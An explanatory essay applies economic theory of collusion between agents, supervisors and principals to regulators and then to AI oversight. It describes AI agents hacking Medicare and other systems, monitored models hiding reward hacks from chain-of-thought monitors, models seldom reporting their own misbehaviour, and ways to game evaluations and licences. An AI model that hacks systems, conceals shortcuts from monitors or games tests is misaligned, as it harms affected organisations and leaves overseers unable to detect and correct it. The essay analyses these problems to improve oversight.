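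By the end of the second year, these areas were collecting about 10 percent more tax than the others. Nearly all the extra money came from a small number of properties of above-average value that officials had added to the tax rolls or revalued. Their owners now paid far more tax but did not report higher bribes. Most other owners paid the same tax as before. When surveyed, they estimated the typical bribe for a property like theirs at about 32 percent more than owners in areas without the scheme did, and they reported that bribes were more common.

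The survey teams' own measurements of the properties suggest that the higher bribes came from collusion, not from collectors on commission threatening honest owners with inflated bills. Owners were typically paying too little tax, while those whose properties had been revalued were paying about the right amount.

This is what the coalition incentive constraint would predict. A bribe saves the owner the tax he avoids, and the team's reward for recording the property correctly is about 30 percent of that tax. The reward is enough to prevent the bribe only if (1 + λf) × 0.3 is at least 1. λf must then be at least 2.33, which means that at least 70 percent of each bribe is lost in the transfer, and few deals in Punjab seem to have lost that much.

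In some areas, Khan and colleagues tied the bonus not just to revenue but also to how accurate the team's assessments were and how satisfied taxpayers were, according to an independent survey. These areas collected about 8 percent more current tax in the second year, compared with 16 percent where only revenue counted, and taxpayers were only slightly happier. A third scheme, which let the department adjust bonuses using its own judgement, had no clear effect on revenue.

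The bribe figures are less reliable than the revenue figures, which the researchers checked against bank records. Owners reported the usual bribe for properties like theirs, not necessarily what they had paid, and they may have assumed that officials on commission would ask for more.

In theory, the government could end this bribery by raising the commission to 100 percent. A taxpayer would then have to pay the collector at least as much as he saved in tax, so he would gain nothing from a bribe. Tirole's owner could sell his workshop to the foreman for the same reason, and states from the Roman empire to the French monarchy similarly sold the right to collect taxes. But the government would receive only the price of that right, and a collector who keeps everything has the strongest possible incentive to demand more than people owe.

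## Evidence from regulators' careers, contracts and accident inquiries

No bribes are paid under a collusion-proof scheme, so researchers have to test the theory through its other predictions. The theory predicts that officials will favour firms that can offer them a later job or spare them criticism if the government leaves room for collusion. It also predicts that a government guarding against collusion will offer firms weaker incentives to cut costs and give its officials less discretion.

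### Patent examiners and their next employers

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Their bonuses, which rarely exceed 10 percent of basic pay, reward output, so refusing a weak application earns them nothing extra. After two years an examiner typically makes between $75,000 and $104,000, including the bonus. The law firms that file applications for inventors like to hire former examiners, and a former examiner with a law degree can start on as much as $160,000. An examiner who wants such a job can overlook a reason to refuse an application, and the office would have to repeat her search to find out. Supervisors must approve a junior examiner's decisions but seldom have time to check them.

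*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners' later careers. Examiners who went on to work in patent law had grant rates 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them. The lowest estimate comes from comparing each examiner's decisions on her future employer's applications with her decisions on other firms' applications, after adjusting for some firms being more successful in general. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not choose easy cases from firms they favoured.

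The examiners who left for firms were also lenient, by about 5 percentage points, towards other firms in their future employer's postcode, where they had presumably hoped for work as well. They also favoured firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. These patterns suggest that the examiners who left had not simply joined firms whose applications had impressed them. The patents they granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that some of the inventions were weaker.

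The direct estimate rests on few cases. Tabakovic and Wollmann's sample shrinks by about 170 when they leave out applications filed by an examiner's later employer, so the leniency amounts to perhaps 15 or 20 extra patents. They also report that the gap averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, but a typical year would contain only about a dozen such applications. The result for neighbouring firms has a smaller margin of error and is better evidence that examiners had their careers in mind.

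None of this requires an explicit agreement, since an examiner may just avoid annoying people she is about to ask for a job. De Chiara and Schwarz conclude that protecting whistle-blowers and watching meetings between firms and regulators can deter bribes, which need an agreement, but do little when both sides merely follow industry customs.

### When employers reward rigour

Investment banks often hire analysts from the agencies that rate their securities. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf 2019) follows 245 Moody's analysts who rated 24,406 securitised products issued between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, and smaller corrections indicate a more accurate analyst. Twenty-seven percent of the analysts later joined a prestigious bank that underwrote deals rated by Moody's, and 13 percent joined one whose deals they had rated themselves.

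deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent left for private law firms. The researchers counted a lawyer as tougher if she won larger damages, referred the case for criminal prosecution or charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who left for private firms won larger damages on average, but otherwise did not differ from their colleagues. Clearer differences appeared among those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC.

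| Study | Evidence that employers reward rigour | Evidence that employers reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patents granted by departing examiners receive 6–9% more citations overall | Examiners grant more, and weaker, patents to later employers |
| Kempf | An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average is 78% (5.5 percentage points) more likely to join a prestigious bank | Optimism about one bank's deals raises the chance of a job at that bank |
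| deHaan and colleagues | Moving from a typical firm to a more specialised one goes with 28% larger damages, and with more criminal cases and charges against chief executives | Some outcomes are weaker for lawyers based in Washington or joining firms with many former SEC staff |

The patent and ratings studies suggest that both readings are right, but about different decisions. Employers want skilled people, which gives an official a reason to do good work in general, as Che argued. They also remember how she treated them, which gives her a reason to favor firms she might join. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found the same split among credit analysts, who inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs but not those of other firms they rated.

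Able people might do better work and get better jobs even if the prospect of a job did not affect their work. Kempf tested this by studying periods when an analyst's chances of being hired changed for outside reasons, such as a rise in banks' demand for staff. When those chances rose by one standard deviation, the same analyst's accuracy improved by 38 to 44 percent. This directly supports Che's theory, although the analysts work for a private company and do not enforce any law.

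The SEC study is weaker evidence against capture than it looks, because it covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges. The favour a company would most want is for the SEC to drop an investigation without filing any, and deHaan and colleagues could not observe investigations that ended that way. They tested for such favours indirectly. They reasoned that SEC lawyers have less freedom to drop a case that the press is following, so any leniency would have to come after filing. Outcomes were no more lenient in those cases.

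Kempf prefers to bar analysts only from joining firms they have recently rated, rather than ban all such moves, because the narrower ban would remove the reason for favours and preserve most of the reward for skill. That could work where each official deals with a few firms. Patent examiners deal with so many firms that a ban on joining any of them would close most of the profession to examiners, and a ban covering only the most frequent applicants would not reduce examiners' leniency towards other possible employers.

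### Keeping firms quiet

Laffont and Tirole counted freedom from public criticism among the rewards a firm can offer a regulator. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) shows how this reward could bias a regulator who wants to do a good job and would never take a bribe.

Suppose a utility's costs have either fallen or not. The regulator can be tough and cut the utility's prices, or be generous and leave them unchanged. Able regulators judge correctly whether costs have fallen 90 percent of the time and less able ones 60 percent, and the two kinds are equally common. Future employers cannot tell them apart. The utility publicises a regulator's mistakes when she has been tough but not when she has been generous.

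If all regulators follow their own judgement, employers who see a tough decision turn out right will put the chance that the regulator is able at 60 percent. If it turns out wrong, they will put it at 20 percent. A generous decision tells them nothing, so they stay at 50 percent. A less able regulator who is tough can therefore expect an average of

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 percent

and protects her reputation by being generous. An able regulator can expect 56 percent and has no such worry. In equilibrium, less able regulators are generous too often, though not always, because employers would otherwise take any tough decision as proof of ability.

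The bias depends on how much a regulator cares about her reputation compared with the satisfaction of having decided well. Leaver assumes that the satisfaction lasts only while she is in office and that the reputation lasts for ever. With a term of T years and an interest rate of i, the relative weight of reputation is

δ = 1/[(1 + i)^(T+1) − 1]

At a 5 percent interest rate, extending a term from five years to six lowers δ from 2.9 to 2.5, so longer terms should make regulators tougher. But Tirole argues that trust between supervisor and agent grows with time, which implies that longer terms make regulators less tough.

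Leaver compared these predictions using data on 99 electric utilities in 39 US states from 1982 to 1990. A state commission that thinks a utility's costs have fallen can open a formal review to lower its prices. An extra year in commissioners' terms raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was 12 points where operating costs had recently fallen most and zero where they had risen most, as the reputation model predicts.

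Five states changed their commissioners' terms during the period, and four ended it with shorter terms. In those five states, the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64 to 5 percent, while in states that kept long terms it fell from 57 to 24 percent. This comparison is suggestive at best, because utilities in the same state answer to the same commission and five commissions are a small sample.

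The records often did not show whether the commission or the utility had asked for a review, and utilities ask when they want higher prices. But household electricity prices were lower where commissioners' terms were longer, which suggests that commissions caused the difference. Leaver estimates that an extra year in the term saved each household about $20 a year. This seems too high, because it assumes that a household used about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year. American households in the 1980s used closer to 9,000, which would make the saving about $6.

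Commissioners with longer terms might also open more reviews because they have learned the job, but reviews dropped soon after states cut terms, before commissioners could have lost any experience. Leaver concludes that the data rule out capture, but they rule out only the version in which trust between commissioner and firm builds up over a long term. A commissioner with a short term must think sooner about her next job, so leniency in return for employment would produce the same pattern. Leaver discounts this explanation because most states had restricted moves into the regulated industry. On either explanation, the frequent rotation that Laffont and Tirole suggested could make regulators more lenient.

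### Contracts in transport and energy

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a legislature that fears capture moves contracts towards cost reimbursement. French cities are a good place to look for this because each hires a company to run its buses and trams under either a fixed-price contract or a cost-plus contract, which reimburses the company's costs. Gagnepain and Ivaldi's *Economic Efficiency and Political Capture in Public Service Contracts* covers 140 contracts in 49 cities between 1987 and 2001. Of these contracts, 59 percent were fixed-price.

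Politics affected the choice of contract. Right-wing councils used fixed prices in 68 percent of contracts and left-wing councils in 48 percent. The operating company's owner also mattered. Fixed prices applied in 91 percent of contracts with the Transdev group, compared with 39 percent for its competitor Agir. Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimate that fixed prices cut an average network's operating costs by €2.6 million a year. They argue that cost-plus contracts survive because councils want to please transport workers, who can earn higher wages when the company is not under pressure to cut costs. Councils that care more about the company's profits choose fixed prices.

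Here the captured party is the elected authority, which is the principal, rather than a supervisor who hides evidence from it. Such capture can weaken or strengthen the incentives in contracts, depending on whether workers or owners have more influence, so the study does not test whether fear of collusion weakens them. It does find evidence against councils using the contracts that Laffont and Tirole recommend to a well-meaning government, but that recommendation assumes no collusion, and many councils probably lacked the expertise to write such contracts. One French transport expert complained in 1987 that the authorities could not even work out how many buses a network needed.

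Research on other industries has the same gap. In *The political economy of incentive regulation*, Guerriero (2013) argues that governments should use stronger incentives where they know more about firms' costs or want more investment, and finds this consistent with American electricity contracts of the 1990s. That pattern does not distinguish his explanation from capture, because in the earlier utility example a better-informed agency also goes with slightly stronger incentives on average, despite the threat of capture. Raising the agency's chance of finding proof from 50 to 80 percent lifts the average effort asked of inefficient firms from 91 to 93 percent of the efficient level, because the agency lacks proof for fewer of them. Wolak (1994) tested whether the regulator of a Californian water utility dealt well with hidden costs, again without including a supervisor who might collude.

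There is very little evidence for this prediction. A proper test would need a change in how easily firms can reward regulators, such as a new ban on regulators later working for those firms, and would check whether governments then let firms keep more of their savings. None of these studies includes such a change. They provide even less evidence about discretion, because the French cities have no separate agency between the council and the operator.

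### The Boeing 737 MAX

Accident inquiries can show what regulators and firms knew, which contracts and career records cannot. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft with the help of Boeing employees whom it authorised to check designs on its behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's unit for this work. Boeing, the agent, therefore paid people who did part of the supervisor's work, as firms did in Gujarat before the audit reform.

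The clearest evidence of concealment concerns pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX, so Boeing had a large stake in what the FAA's training specialists knew. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those specialists about MCAS, which Boeing had extended to operate at low speeds. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots, the only person to stand trial. Boeing's admission describes an agent misleading its supervisor, which does not require the supervisor to collude.

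The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA fit the theory more closely. In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported that several of them knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The staff found no evidence that these employees had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. They resemble the auditor in Acemoglu's model, who fears losing her position, more than the foreman in Tirole's, who is paid to keep quiet.

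Other failures could have happened even with a completely loyal regulator. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the low-speed change but key certification engineers and training specialists did not. A bonus for reporting evidence would not have led those engineers and specialists to report a change they did not know about. An international panel of aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that the FAA's Boeing office had too few experienced specialists and could not assess MCAS independently.

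After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and the estimate became public only in December 2019, when the House committee released it. The committee's staff also reported that FAA managers overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected. This looks more like capture as the theory describes it, but the inquiries did not trace these decisions to any reward. Managers could have made the same choices because they trusted Boeing's engineers or feared the disruption of grounding a fleet.

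In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over which of their employees may act on the agency's behalf. Unlike the reform in Gujarat, the law left manufacturers paying those employees.

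## AI developers, their auditors and governments

A government that wants to know whether an advanced AI model is safe depends on the developer for most of the facts, because the developer runs the tests and keeps the records of what the model did. In the terms used so far, the government is the principal, the developer is the agent, and the supervisor is whoever examines the model for the government, such as a public institute or an outside auditor. The developer's stake is the harm a bad finding would do it, such as a delayed release, a fine or stricter rules for its next model. A server log that shows a model breaking into a computer is close to hard information, while an evaluator's opinion that a model is too risky to release is soft information.

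### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) running inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. It failed to get private data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

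OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of old agent runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. By then 92 days had passed since the breach, and OpenAI had told no one in the government for the first 83.

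The delay does not prove collusion, because nobody was supervising OpenAI for the Australian government. OpenAI said that it learned of the breach only in August, that the agent's behaviour was unintentional and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. The delay continued for 29 days after OpenAI knew of the breach, which slow checking might explain.

The case does show how much the government relied on the company. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Unlike the worker in Tirole's model, who volunteers only good news, OpenAI volunteered bad news, perhaps because it expected the story to come out anyway or wanted to keep the government's trust.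 Other developers may choose not to report, and a government that relies on voluntary reports cannot tell how many breaches it is missing.

Australia now plans to make reporting compulsory, which both companies said they would welcome. A duty to report is weak if the government has no other way of finding out about breaches. Suppose that reporting a breach costs a developer $20 million in lost business, and that the government would discover 5 percent of unreported breaches. The developer then expects to save money by not reporting unless discovery would cost it more than $400 million. If the government could discover half of unreported breaches, that threshold would fall to $40 million.

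The Australian plan is meant to raise both figures. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models, which the government's AI Safety Institute would carry out. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

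A duty to report known incidents also gives a developer a reason not to look for them. OpenAI found this breach by searching its old records, and a company that feared a heavy fine might search less. One proposal from the Australian government's review would create an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm, so a company could not escape liability simply because it had not looked for incidents.

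The European Union's code of practice asks AI developers to keep track of evidence of incidents in advance, because it may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice an incident (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). Developers that sign the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the United States, a government task force has told AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). California's 2025 law on advanced AI also relied on developers' own accounts, requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

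### Auditors on the developer's payroll

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed an AI accord with the White House. On 3 December 2026, each agreed to set up a safety team and engage an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance with the accord by the same date. The accord is nonbinding (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

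Each company therefore hires its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform. Reuters mentions no limit on whom a company may choose, no government rechecking and no requirement that the auditor report to anyone outside the company. The standards due in January could still add such rules.

An auditor in this position may stay quiet even if nobody offers it a bribe. Suppose it makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a damaging report has a 60% chance of ending the contract, writing one costs the auditor $3 million on average. If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering a suppressed finding, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $30 million for reporting to be the more profitable choice.

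In Acemoglu's model, a company's threat to dismiss its auditor works best when the company also has innocent reasons to change auditors and the auditor would struggle to replace the client. Both conditions seem likely in AI auditing, because AI changes so fast that a developer can plausibly say it needs different expertise, and an auditor that specialises in the most advanced models has few possible clients.

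Kofman and Lawarree also combined an internal auditor with an external one, but their external auditor worked for the shareholders and never took bribes. Under the accord the developer pays both auditors, so the external one does not provide the independent check that made Kofman and Lawarree's scheme work. It can still find things that the internal team missed, and it may have a reputation to protect with clients outside the AI industry.

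For now, the companies may have little reason to suppress an auditor's findings, because a bad report under a nonbinding accord carries no set penalty. The lack of a penalty also limits what the audits can achieve. In Gujarat, truthful reports reduced pollution mainly at plants where the board was likely to act on them. If the US government later attached penalties to the auditors' findings but let developers keep hiring the auditors, developers would have more to gain from a favourable report, and auditors would face more pressure to write one.

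### Europe's power to inspect

The EU has two ways of getting an outside evaluation. In one, set out in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models appoint independent external evaluators themselves. The developers must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission.

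A developer can skip the external evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's conditions. It can also skip it if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This second exemption makes sense where experts are scarce, but it gives a developer that wants to avoid evaluation little reason to offer evaluators attractive terms.

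The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92* of the Act (Commission's consolidated text), the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the law if the information it has requested from the developer is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

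*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and everything that the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot follow what the evaluators are testing. The principal (the Commission) can therefore obtain hard information without the consent of the agent (the developer).

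It also deals with favours by requiring the Commission, when judging an expert's independence, to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude her. The rules for the scientific panel, published on EUR-Lex, call for adequate pay for experts who work at the AI Office's request, so panel members do not need fees from developers.

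The article on experts requires them to stay independent during their appointment but has no rule about whom they may work for afterwards. The same regulation is stricter with the outside advisers whom an accused developer hires to read unredacted documents in its case. The Commission must be told if one of them joins that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. That rule protects business secrets, but with a similar one for its own experts, the Commission would at least know whether developers were hiring the people who had evaluated them.

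| Arrangement | Who chooses and funds the supervisor | Access to evidence | Favours that could matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Depends on the developer | Fees, renewed contracts and better access |
| EU code of practice | The developer | The developer must provide adequate access | Fees and renewed contracts |
| European Commission evaluation | The Commission | Up to what the developer's employees can see | Later jobs and contracts |
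| Australian plan | The government | Penalties for refusing independent checks | Later jobs and contracts |

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. It was still assessing the replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could begin that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

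The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these hacks. If it does not, the EU's strongest powers would not apply to some of the behaviour that only developers can observe, because a model may act dangerously long before anyone outside the company can use it.

### Why evaluators need developers' help

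Keeping evaluators away from developers would make favours harder to pass, but would also leave evaluators with less to report. Under the EU code, developers should give evaluators, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, a view of its internal workings, relevant training data and the results of earlier tests. Evaluators with access only to the public product would have to guess at much of this. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

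In the earlier utility example, with a transfer cost of 1, a bribable agency that finds proof half the time is worth more to the legislature than an incorruptible one that finds it less than about 28 percent of the time. A government that cut evaluators off from developers could therefore lose more from weaker detection than it gained from honesty.

But if access is voluntary, it is also a favour. A developer may give up very little by granting early access to a new model, while that access may be worth a great deal to an evaluator whose research and reputation depend on it. In that case the transfer cost λf is negative, as in the Bonn experiment. Even an evaluator who receives no money may worry that a harsh report will exclude her from the next round of testing.

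A legal right to access reduces this worry because the developer can no longer take access away. It does not remove the worry entirely, because someone at the company still has to explain how a system works and where the problems might be, and can do so helpfully or grudgingly.

Governments also need staff who understand the technology, and many people who do have worked for developers. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model because it had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching people directly, hiring quickly and paying more than government usually does.

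Recruits from the industry know where to look for evidence, but may later want to return to it. Kempf's suggestion to bar analysts only from firms they have recently rated would be harder to apply in AI. The drafters expected the EU's strictest rules to cover only 5 to 15 developers, so an official who had evaluated several of them would have few left to join. Higher government pay would make leaving less attractive without barring officials from industry jobs.

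The drafters also recommended that the AI Office set up a channel that lets whistle-blowers contact it anonymously. An employee can point to evidence that an evaluator would not know to ask for. But if only a handful of people knew about a failed test, an investigation soon after a complaint could reveal who had complained. Under Chassang and Padró i Miquel's remedy, the AI Office would also carry out regular inspections that no complaint had prompted.

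### Private regulators and the problem with bounties

Some proposals would create a market in supervision. A government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay these regulators. In the model, a regulator can invest in good detection methods or save the money and detect nothing. Companies see which it has done before deciding whether to develop their systems safely.

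Suppose good methods cost a regulator $1 million, and companies behave safely only if their regulator has them. The government offers a bounty of $3 million for each unsafe company caught. A regulator that invests in good methods never collects the bounty, because its companies all behave safely, so it loses $1 million. One that doesn't invest also catches nobody, but it has spent nothing. Regulators therefore choose not to invest, and the companies behave unsafely.

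Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. If the payment is $3 million, a good regulator nets $2 million. A bad one loses the payment once the government discovers what it missed.

The bounty in Bova and colleagues' model resembles the bonus for evidence in Tirole's, but good supervision removes the misconduct that a regulator would earn the bounty for finding. In Tirole's model, a utility's low costs remain even when a regulator can detect them, so a good regulator can still earn the bonus.

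The set-up does not include secret payments from companies to regulators, and adding them changes the amounts. Suppose the government discovers half of all missed violations. A regulator that hides one then risks losing $1.5 million on average. If the developer would lose $100 million from a delayed release, it can deliver favours worth $50 million even if half their value is lost on the way. To outbid it, the government would have to pay the regulator $100 million, since

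(1 + λf) × 0.5 × payment ≥ stake

A payment can therefore be large enough to make regulators invest but far too small to deter them from colluding. Bova and colleagues also warn that overly generous payments can lead to excessive regulation where the wider risks are modest. A government that wanted to prevent collusion might do better to check regulators' work more often. It could also assign regulators to companies itself, instead of letting them compete to be chosen by the companies they oversee, as the proposal does.

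### Licences that depend on test results

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask what a regulator can achieve if it sees only how a model performs on test cases. The provider knows more about its model than the regulator does, and a bad model may pass by luck. To make entry worthwhile only for providers that meet its standard, the regulator charges an entry fee and offers licences whose value depends on the test results.

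Suppose the standard is an error rate below 10 percent and the entry fee is $900,000. The licence is worth $1 million if the model handles a randomly chosen case correctly and nothing if it fails. A provider whose model errs 5 percent of the time expects $950,000 and enters. A provider whose model errs 15 percent of the time expects $850,000 and stays out, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the model misses the standard.

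This can fail when a standard has several parts. Suppose a model has to err less than 10 percent of the time for each of two groups of users. One model errs 15 percent of the time for the first group and never for the second, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that switches between them at random errs 7.5 percent of the time for each group and passes, although it has improved neither model.

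A provider might randomly mix two models that each fail the regulator's standard and find that the mixture meets it. The expected value of any licence to this provider is the average of its values for the two models. If the provider could not recover the entry fee with either model alone, it cannot recover it with the mixture. The regulator must therefore either admit a model that fails its standard or turn away a provider that meets it. Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme can separate good providers from bad ones exactly when the set of failing results is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (a random mixture of failing models also fails).

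Their model has only a provider and a regulator, so it leaves out collusion with a separate supervisor. In practice, the regulator might hire an evaluator to choose the test cases. In the single-standard example, a provider whose model errs 15 percent of the time would lose $50,000 by entering. If the evaluator chose easier cases that brought the measured error rate down to 5 percent, the provider would gain $50,000 and could share some of it with the evaluator. The regulator would see an ordinary test result and have no reason to suspect a deal.

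## AI systems as the supervised party

Developers also have to supervise their own AI systems, which increasingly carry out long tasks with little human help. Here the developer is the principal, the AI system is the agent, and the supervisor is a safety team or another model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement. One advanced model, called a monitor, reads what another model does and the text in which it plans its actions, so that the developer can stop the monitored model before it causes harm.

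This looks like Tirole's hierarchy. The system may break a rule to finish its task, the monitor may find out, and the developer relies on the monitor to report it. But the collusion models make assumptions that fit officials and firms better than software:

| Assumption | Regulator and firm | Monitor and AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of finding proof, p, is fixed | Records exist whether or not the regulator looks | The system writes much of the evidence itself |
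| The agent has to buy silence | Money, jobs or goodwill | Useful work, agreeable answers or nothing at all |
| The supervisor wants the bonus | Officials care about income and careers | A model earns nothing, and rewards reach it only in training |
| Supervisor and agent have separate interests | They work for different organisations | They may be copies of one model |
| A secret deal needs trust | Trust grows over repeated dealings | Copies may act alike without ever having met |

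### Evidence that the system writes itself

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that reading these steps could be far more effective for catching cheating on programming tasks than watching only a model's actions and answers. They found that even GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model.

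But written reasoning is soft information. A system can leave out a step or give a reason that had no effect on its answer, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that written reasoning is not always faithful. Monitoring can therefore fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, as Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) reports. The theory of soft information described earlier is of limited help, because it deals with a principal who cannot check the supervisor's report, not a supervisor who cannot check the reasoning it reads.

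An accident at Google shows how training can spoil this evidence. During one training run, a penalty for reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended, was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

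If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that relied only on the reasoning could have caught at most 89 percent of shortcuts at the start and 64 percent at the end. The penalty probably caused the change, because in a comparable run where it could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This was one small run, and no released model came out of it. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

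In Laffont and Tirole's model, how the legislature uses proof does not affect how often the agency finds it. But in Google's training run, acting on the evidence made it scarcer. Firms can react in a similar way by keeping fewer records, but someone at the firm has to decide to do so, whereas nobody made such a decision in the training run.

Outsiders may not know how much a given AI system can control its written reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it did not exist yet.

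The evidence may be getting scarcer for other reasons too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. Some new designs may also leave less reasoning for monitors to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the step-by-step reasoning that most such models use.

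Even a loyal supervisor is worth less as p falls. In the earlier utility example with a transfer cost of 1, cutting the agency's chance of finding proof from 50 to 10 percent would reduce the value of its information from $1.5 million to about $0.3 million. If that chance were zero, the agency would never earn its bonus, so raising the bonus would have no effect.

A developer might instead ask the system to report itself. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave four reasoning models a tool to do this and let them decide when to use it. On average, they reported their own misbehaviour in about 16 percent of the cases that warranted it. Their reports tended to concern minor or harmless matters, and never severe misbehaviour. This resembles Tirole's worker, who would never volunteer proof that hurts him, but low reporting alone does not prove concealment, because a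 model that fails to recognise its own misbehaviour would not report it either.

### Penalties and the chance of being caught

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses a system that earns reward for completing its mission and loses some of it when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward on average, so if breaking the rule earns more even after penalties, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle to get around.

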